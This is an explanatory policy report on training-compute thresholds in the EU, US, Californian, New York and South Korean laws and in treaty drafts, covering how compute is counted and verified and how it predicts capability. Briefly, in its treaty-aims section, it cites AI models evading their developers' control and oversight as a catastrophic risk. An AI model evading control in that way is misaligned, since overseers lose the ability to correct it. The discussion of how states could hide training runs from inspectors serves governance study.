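# Training compute thresholds as a shared limit for AI treaties with different aims

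## What a training-compute threshold is and what a treaty might want from it

A training-compute threshold is the number of calculations a developer can use to train an AI model before a legal rule applies. The European Union, California and South Korea have such thresholds in law, and since 2023 researchers and campaigners have proposed writing one into an international treaty. Some hope to keep dangerous tools away from people who would do harm with them, others to prevent the creation of AI systems that nobody can control, and others to slow a contest between states, above all the United States and China. Whether one threshold could serve all these aims depends first on which calculations it includes.

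### What the number counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps that computers perform while training a model. Each step, such as one multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training means showing the model large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. The totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten, and raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computation. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts 10^26 FLOP at roughly five times the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

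A total amount of training compute is easy to confuse with a speed, because chip makers rate their products in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used both measures (Federal Register, 2023). One reporting duty covered models above 10^26 operations in total, and another covered computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

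There is no agreed standard for which stages of development count toward a model's total training compute. Development normally begins with pre-training, a very large run on broad data. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance concern pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total (up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model). Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and someone would have to redo the count each time.

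Legislators have mostly chosen to count more than pre-training. An explanatory clause of the EU AI Act includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. California's SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, includes compute used for reinforcement learning and any other material modification by the developer. The wider count makes sense because, by estimates that Heim and Koessler themselves cite, post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Their argument about cost also weakens as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

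Inference compute is the number of operations used to run a model after training. One request takes very little compute, but a popular model answers so many that the total can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. More inference compute can also improve results, for instance when a user runs the same prompt many times and keeps the best answer. A developer can therefore shift some compute from training to inference and still get an equally capable system. None of the legal thresholds described below counts the operations used to answer users' requests.

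### Caps and triggers

A treaty can use the same threshold as a trigger or as a cap. A trigger allows training above the threshold but requires the developer to report it, test the model or obtain approval, while a cap forbids training above the threshold. A trigger becomes a cap in practice if an authority must approve every large training run and never does. Caps can also have exceptions. Some of the proposals that *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* covers would let a multinational safety consortium train above the cap, or would exempt training runs with strong evidence of safety.

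How accurate a compute threshold needs to be depends on whether it is a trigger or a cap. A trigger set too low creates unnecessary paperwork for regulators and developers of harmless models, but a cap at the same level would forbid those models and forgo any benefits they might have brought. This is probably why Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly as triggers. They consider compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for large-scale harm, so they would use it to select models for scrutiny and then base the required safeguards on the findings. They accept precautionary measures based on compute alone only if regulators can lift them when they prove unnecessary, so their argument is not enough to justify a permanent cap.

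### Why regulators settle for a proxy

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but they regulate training compute as a proxy because nobody can measure capabilities early enough. Capability tests require a trained model, so a dangerous model would already exist by the time the results arrived. Thieves could copy its parameters and strip out its safeguards, and its developer might already be using it internally. In contrast, a developer can estimate training compute from its plans before the run starts, and an outside party, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the total without learning how the model works.

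Tests can also miss a model's abilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can certify that a system is safe. Some abilities have also appeared with little warning. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. This dispute may matter less to a regulator, because in many dangerous tasks only a fully correct answer does harm.

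California's SB 53 lists practical criteria that favor a proxy such as training compute. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a covered model every year and to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Capability tests do poorly on these criteria, but they may still be the better guide to risk. Heim and Koessler make this point too, and would therefore use compute first to narrow down which models to test.

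### Three aims for a treaty

**Preventing misuse.** A treaty with this aim would try to stop people such as terrorists or criminal hackers from deliberately using AI to cause large-scale harm. SB 53 lists one such danger, a model that gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Terrorists and criminals do not sign treaties, so the agreement would have to work through states and developers to ensure that models capable of giving this help either do not exist or stay behind effective safeguards. It would succeed if AI gave would-be attackers no significant new ability to cause mass harm. Powerful models could still exist, as long as attackers could not access their dangerous abilities.

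A treaty aimed at **preventing loss of control** would stop all developers, including careful and well-meaning ones and those who work for governments, from creating AI systems that act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. SB 53 names a model's "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to address the possibility that a model they use only internally gets around their oversight. Restricting public access would therefore not be enough. Success would mean that nobody trains such a system before there is good evidence that people can control it, because a single exception could defeat the treaty's purpose.

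**Slowing a race.** In a race, each state speeds up AI development for fear of falling behind its rival, and Scholefield and colleagues report a common worry that this pressure will lead states to neglect safety. A treaty with this aim would hold states, and the companies they host or fund, to an agreed pace. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes "pacing" as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction produce AI above a specified level of capability. The treaty succeeds if each government can see that its rival is not pulling ahead, and so has less reason to hurry. A limit could help even if nothing especially dangerous happened at the number chosen, so long as each side trusted that the other was keeping to it.

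These aims overlap in practice. Lifland and colleagues, for example, want to slow development mainly to reduce existential risk, and SB 53 covers both misuse and loss of control. But a treaty that met one aim could still fail to meet another.

### Thresholds already in law

The EU AI Act has the lowest general threshold among the main examples. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The consolidated text of July 2026 keeps that figure and requires the Commission to amend it when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. The rule has applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). A much lower figure,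 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, but it is only indicative (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set its main reporting threshold at 10^26, with a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Specialised scientific models can need very little compute compared with leading language models, as was the case for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

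US states then adopted the same figure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It has two tiers, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). An earlier version also covered "distilled" models, small ones that learn to imitate a larger one, but the final text leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

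South Korea also chose 10^26 (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Its law took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, but Yoo (2026) reported for the news service MLex that there would be a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What follows above it | Status, December 2026 | Source |
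|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies | European Commission; Heim and Koessler |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 | Federal Register; White House |
| The same order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | The same reports | Revoked January 2025 | Federal Register; White House |
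| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force | AGORA; National Law Review |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Risk-management and user-protection duties | In force, with a grace period for fines | Cooley; Yoo |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Disclosures and incident reports; heavier duties for large developers | Starts January 2027 | MultiState; Davis Polk |

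Every threshold in the table is a trigger, but several treaty proposals contain caps, which tend to be lower. Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it for everyone above 2.5 × 10^25. In the EU, a company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks. The run would fall below California's threshold, and Bilge's draft would make it illegal everywhere.

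### From reporting rules to treaty drafts

Domestic rules and treaty drafts began at almost the same time. In 2023, the year of Biden's order, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global compute cap, and Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify states, with a suggested threshold of 10^24. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, while California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that also used 10^26. Scholefield and colleagues credit domestic measures like these with setting a precedent for the treaty proposals. The treaty drafters mainly borrowed the unit of measurement, but chose their own levels and often used the threshold for a different purpose.

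In a 2025 review, Scholefield and colleagues found that most proposed AI treaties would regulate by training compute. They recommended a conditional treaty, which is a middle option between a trigger and a cap. Development above the threshold would require rigorous oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, has since drafted an agreement based on a cap.

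The debate in 2026 has been more urgent and less tied to a particular number. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development (quoted by Lifland and colleagues). In September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot.

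As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force limits training compute. The nearest candidate for a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first of its kind. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no compute threshold. It is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026.

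Talks between the United States and China have produced a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) and an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither report mentions a compute limit. The EU AI Act binds 27 countries to a common threshold, but it is legislation within an existing union, and its threshold triggers obligations rather than capping compute.

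## Why computing power can be counted, withheld and checked

States are more likely to accept a limit on training compute if each can check that the others respect it. Training compute is easier to check than the other inputs to AI, mainly because the chips that supply it are physical objects. But inspectors have to infer the number of operations in a training run from the chips or from a description of the model, and most of the difficulties of verification arise in that inference.

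### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name four properties that make compute governable: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. They rate compute "high" on all four, and rate no other input to training "high" on any. These ratings are judgements, not measurements.

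Large AI computing sites are hard to hide. They hold tens of thousands of chips in buildings that can cover several football fields, and they draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. Building one takes permits and up to several billion dollars. A determined owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are doing, since most data centres run some work unrelated to AI.

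Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip running one job is also unavailable for another. By contrast, anyone who has a copy of a dataset, algorithm or trained model can make more copies at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A group of states could therefore deny chips to a country that broke a treaty, but they could not take back a published training method.

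Compute is also easy to quantify. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and network bandwidth, whereas nobody can measure a research team's talent so directly.

Finally, very few companies can make advanced AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. The United States used this concentration in October 2022, when it banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. But only states with influence over these companies can withhold chips, and their advantage may not last. Sastry and colleagues report concerns that the export controls are speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips.

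These arguments concern hardware, but Heim and Koessler make a related case for the total compute used in training. They list six useful features of this total. Two of them, that it can be measured early and verified by outsiders, are the main reasons regulators settle for a proxy. The total is also easy to calculate, and it tracks risk to some extent, which they call its most important and perhaps most controversial feature.

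Developers also cannot easily game the total amount of training compute. With a given training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, because a developer could lower it without making the model much less capable.

The last feature Heim and Koessler list is that training cost rises with compute. They estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, and ten times as much for 10^26. Thresholds at these levels exempt most universities and small companies. A fixed threshold exempts fewer of them over time, however, because the computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years.

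### Two ways to count

An inspector who knows the design of a model can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six per parameter and token. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

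6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 but above the 10^24 that Trager and colleagues suggested for an international body.

The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts, but the error is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, tests the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Models known as mixtures of experts use only part of their parameters for each token, so for these N includes only the active ones.

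The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is typically 20% to 60% in language-model training, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format. At 40% utilisation, these chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is plausible because large training runs usually last two to four months.

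The result of the hardware formula can also depend heavily on an unstated assumption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which its draft treaty would forbid training. Sixteen chips running for 730 days provide about 1.01 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each chip would have to sustain 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. This is practically the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or about half its peak in 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic and ordinary utilisation, the same cluster would need three to ten years.

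The two methods roughly agree when both have good data. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 published estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). An annex to the study specifies the harmonic mean instead, but for a typical difference this changes the result by just over 1%.

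They prefer the hardware method for regulation because it requires developers to reveal less. Outsiders can roughly check how many chips a company has, whereas developers guard the design of their models and the size of their datasets. But the method cannot easily distinguish between activities run on the same chips, which matters if a law counts only some of those activities.

### Choices that change the total

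A treaty would have to define which operations count, because otherwise two states could report different compute totals for the same model. California's SB 53 settles only some of these choices. The European study covers more of them but has no legal force.

| Choice | California SB 53 | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Integer and floating-point operations both count | All formats count equally |
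| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Left out if other models could reuse the data |
| Failed and experimental runs | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Post-training by the same developer | Counts | Counts, though minor items need no detailed tracking |
| Post-training by another developer | Changes count, but the law does not specify whose original run it means | Original and added compute both count |

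The number format determines how many bits a computer uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed but makes little difference to what a model learns from a given number of operations. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore train much the same model, with the same total FLOP, in about half the time. An inspector who wrongly assumed 16-bit speeds would miss about half the operations. When a cluster mixes formats and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues would assume the fastest format and accept that the result may be too high.

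The formula is harder to apply to some new designs. BitNet replaces most multiplications with simpler operations, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the formula's factor of 6 could fall to 0.16 for such models. They derive this figure from energy savings, not from a count of operations. If a treaty adopted the lower factor, a developer could train a BitNet model of a given size on almost 40 times as much data before reaching the threshold.

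Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models have generated. The EU AI Act's explanatory clause counts the compute used to generate this data, but Erben and colleagues would leave it out when the data could serve other models too, as human-written text does. They also doubt that anyone could count this compute reliably, because a developer might generate a hundred answers for every one it keeps.

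One proposal would count the compute used to generate training data if that data depends on the current state of the model being trained. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Leaving out the self-play would make its total more than 500 times smaller. Similar methods are emerging in language models, so whether to count the compute used to generate data could matter more to a treaty than any error in the formulas for estimating compute.

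Developers test many ideas, including some that fail, before the final training run. Erben and colleagues don't count these experiments because they add to general knowledge rather than directly to the finished model. Leaving them out is reasonable for deciding which model deserves scrutiny, but it would make cheating easier under a treaty. Experiments run on the same chips as real training, so a government could pass off a forbidden run as a series of failed experiments.

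Post-training's share of total compute varies widely. One round of preference training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute already used to train the model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% of its training compute for post-training. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it.

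When one company improves another's model, the computing power used by both would be added together. MIRI's draft instead sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, and this limit also applies to models older than the treaty.

Combining finished models leaves another gap in the count. If a developer joined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single mixture of experts, their training compute would total 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, and they admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute. They have seen no evidence of this, but a cap would create a stronger incentive to do it than the reporting duties they had in mind.

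### What another state could verify

Satellite images can reveal large data centres, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats them only as a supplement, since a state could build underground or even underwater. A stronger method is to track chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with inspectors checking the location and owner of a random sample. This should be easier for new chips, because few companies make them. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and Nvidia alone shipped an estimated half a million H100s in 2023 and planned to ship at least three times as many in 2024.

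Training a large model keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks or months, and its pattern of power use can differ from that of other work. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might be able to use these signs to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. They cite Scher and Thiergart (2024) for the view that this could be valuable, but consider the signs too coarse to prove compliance on their own.

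Cloud companies already collect much of the relevant data for billing, according to Erben and colleagues. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU could not rely on its own laws to obtain it. Developers can also split a training run between several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same corporation as their cloud provider.

The easiest way to check a declared total is to compare the hardware estimate with the model estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a violation. That margin is wide for a treaty, since the EU's and California's thresholds also differ by a factor of ten. The comparison also fails if a developer falsifies both figures consistently.

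Inspectors could also repeat random parts of the declared training on computers they trust, to see whether they get approximately the same results. This would test whether the declared run took place as described, but it would not rule out a second, secret run on the same chips. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for all the time the chips were active.

Suppose a developer declares the run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP from the earlier example, on H100s with 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it should take about 4.4 million chip-hours. If electricity meter readings imply 6 million, the unexplained 1.6 million would be enough for another 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice MIRI's limit. But if the developer achieved only 30% utilisation, the declared run would account for nearly all of the 6 million chip-hours.

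Inspectors could protect themselves by assuming high utilisation, but then they would accuse honest developers of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest helping developers reach the assumed utilisation, and comparing the chips' power use with the pattern expected from the declared work. Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from power use. The conversion would need careful testing because it depends on the number format, clock speed, cooling and how often the chip fetches data from memory.

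### Which methods exist already

The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, none of which needs new technology. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a government that used a small, loyal and closely watched team. There will also be fewer witnesses if AI takes over more of the research.

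Technical methods could give more precise answers, but they were not ready when Baker and colleagues assessed them in 2025. One approach is to have AI chips keep signed records of their own work. Nvidia and others already offer some of the necessary security features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted them with the AI company Anthropic. But such features have a poor security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Some flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

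Devices separate from the chips avoid part of this problem because engineers could add them to existing data centres. Some would record the data that passes between chips, and others would measure power use. The most thorough recorders would require new hardware next to the chips, and the power sensors depend on an uncertain conversion from energy to operations. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, states could get around both kinds of device and the features built into chips.

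In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that rules on computation in data centres were not verifiable at the time but would be after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines purpose-built devices in each data centre with a shared facility that both sides have inspected, where computers could check sensitive data without revealing it. If states signed a treaty before such systems existed, they would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence.

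### Why larger runs are easier to detect

Training with ten times as much compute takes ten times as many chips or ten times as long. The table shows what a 100-day run would need, assuming H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The power figures exclude cooling and are based on the consumption that Sastry and colleagues give for an eight-chip system.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
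|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 4 kilowatts |
| 10^23 | 29 | 37 kilowatts |
| 10^24 | 290 | 370 kilowatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3.7 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 37 megawatts |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs an industrial site and a large staff, whereas the equipment for 10^23 would fit in an ordinary room. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, or roughly 10^25 FLOP and above. MIRI acknowledges that larger runs are much easier to notice, and that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. It still chose a low limit because it gives more weight to the danger of setting one too high.

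Small runs can also be hidden inside large, declared data centres. Under the same assumptions, 100,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. A secret run of 10^24 operations would be about 0.3% of that, far less than the uncertainty about utilisation. A cap at 10^24 would therefore need much more precise measurement than one at 10^26, even if inspectors knew the location of every large cluster.

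Two trends could also make large runs harder to detect. Developers are getting better at spreading training across several sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that doing so will reduce efficiency only slightly, which means inspectors would have to watch small data centres too. Chips are also becoming faster, which lowers every figure in the middle column of the table. Because of faster chips and better algorithms, Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep any fixed amount of compute off limits indefinitely.

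## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

Even a perfectly verified compute limit would prevent harm only if training compute predicts how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler describe this relationship as a chain of correlations. More training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with higher risk. Benchmark scores add another link, because researchers learn about capabilities mainly from tests. The evidence is strongest for the link between compute and prediction error, and weakest for the link between capabilities and risk.

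### From compute to prediction error

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. The error in these predictions, or loss, is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss falls in a regular way as training runs grow, and the formulas that describe this pattern are known as scaling laws. A widely used one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), and Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) build on it in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*:

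L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict every next word. A / N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

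Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D. If a developer splits compute optimally between parameters (N) and data (D), the avoidable error (L − E) is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β were both 0.3, the exponent would be −0.15, and ten times as much compute would cut the avoidable error by about 29%. Another tenfold increase would cut the remainder by about 29%.

Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models from many developers, in which larger training runs clearly tend to have lower loss. The exact formula for this relationship is less certain. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tests it on nine datasets, and the error in predicting runs with more training data was over seven times as large for one collection of language models as for another. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the formula's mathematical form may result from fitting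 too few alternatives to the data.

A scaling law also assumes fixed methods and data, so its constants change if a developer improves the data or the design of the model. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes, for example, that transformers, the design behind current language models, gain more from extra parameters than the older LSTM design did. A regulator therefore cannot use a scaling law to predict how good every model trained with 10^25 FLOP will be, although a developer can use one to predict what ten times as much compute would do for a single training recipe.

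### From prediction error to benchmark scores

Loss matters to a regulator only because it is related to performance on useful or dangerous tasks. Loss predicts this performance less reliably than compute predicts loss. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called loss an unreliable predictor of performance on individual tasks, and noted that larger models had done worse on some of them, although further scaling reversed some of these results. According to Erben and colleagues, average performance over many tasks is easier to predict.

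Mertens and colleagues measured how much of the variation in language models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, can be explained by training compute. They used data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effect of compute from the effects of the release period and the developer. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 30% to about 49% on average.

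Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. In the full sample, compute, release period and developer together left nearly half of the variation unexplained. This remainder may reflect differences in fine-tuning, specialisation or luck.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They got this figure by using their equation to break down the scores of only two record-holders, Llama 2 70B from the first part of the period and GPT-4.5 from the last. GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much compute, so even large differences in efficiency could explain only a small part of the improvement. Its training compute, about 10^27.6 FLOP, is an outside estimate, but the main pattern held when they left out all models with such estimates. The study also excluded reasoning models,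 which work through a problem at length before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, but scale was still the largest factor.

Two other results from the same study are less encouraging for a threshold. First, extra compute made less difference to large models. Ten times the compute tripled the odds of a correct answer among the smaller half of the major developers' models, but multiplied them by only 1.6 among the larger half. Second, efficiency varied widely even among models that the same developer released in the same period. Models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match models at the 90th percentile, and 186 times as much on a mathematics test. By comparison, the EU's threshold and California's differ by a factor of ten.

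Regulators also need to know how well compute predicts the scores of future models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They ordered 38 models by release date, fitted six forecasting methods to the earlier ones and compared the forecasts with the later models' scores on six benchmarks. Two methods predicted scores directly from either training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the scores. This measure was either an Elo rating, based on people's choices between pairs of answers, or a single number summarising results on other benchmarks.

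The table gives the typical error for frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than any model with less compute or an earlier release date.

| Method | Error using training compute (percentage points) | Error using release date (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this is because the date reflects both growth in compute and improvements in methods, while compute reflects only the first. A treaty cannot limit the date, but the result suggests that a fixed number of operations will correspond to different capabilities at different times. Each test included few frontier models, so the errors in the table are uncertain. On all the later models, including those behind the frontier, compute predicted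 performance better than release date did, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6.

These studies share a gap in their data because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. Denain (2025) reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that scores rise with compute, but the data leave out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because there are no compute estimates for them. There is therefore least evidence about the models that a threshold is meant to cover. Whatever its aim, a treaty that required developers to report their training compute would help fill this gap.

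### From benchmark scores to real abilities

A model can do well on a test without being able to do the corresponding work. One check is whether scores on ordinary benchmarks predict success on longer, more realistic tasks.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues then compared each model's position on the scale with its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models with known time horizons and checked it on the rest. The combined scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared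 with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data.

This is good evidence that a general ability underlies many scores. However, time horizons also come from tests, so the result does not show how models perform in ordinary work or when an attacker uses them.

General ability can also be a poor guide to a particular skill. The research organisation Epoch AI compared individual benchmarks with its general capability index and found a median correlation of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each benchmark is an input to the index. If a treaty is mainly about one dangerous skill, such as helping to design a pathogen, a model's general ability may be a poor predictor of it.

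A model's score also depends on the software around it, which provides tools, instructions and further attempts. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software development. The best public system they knew of that used the same model, and so the same training compute, solved 62.2%. That system had more elaborate tools or instructions and may have used more compute to run. Training compute alone therefore does not determine what a model can do, and the people who set up a model may find abilities that its developer missed.

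### From abilities to harm

Heim and Koessler argue for the link between abilities and harm but do not measure it. A more capable model could help people do more dangerous things, and organisations are likely to rely on it for more important work. But harm also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how skilled they are, on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well institutions cope with emergencies. Some risks may fall as models improve, since a more accurate and robust model makes fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler say there is too little data to tell which effect is larger.

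The same model can also become more or less dangerous without any change in its abilities. Erben and colleagues point out that society may adapt, for instance by using other AI systems for defence. A compute threshold would also treat two models trained with the same amount of compute alike, even if safety training had taught only one of them to refuse dangerous requests.

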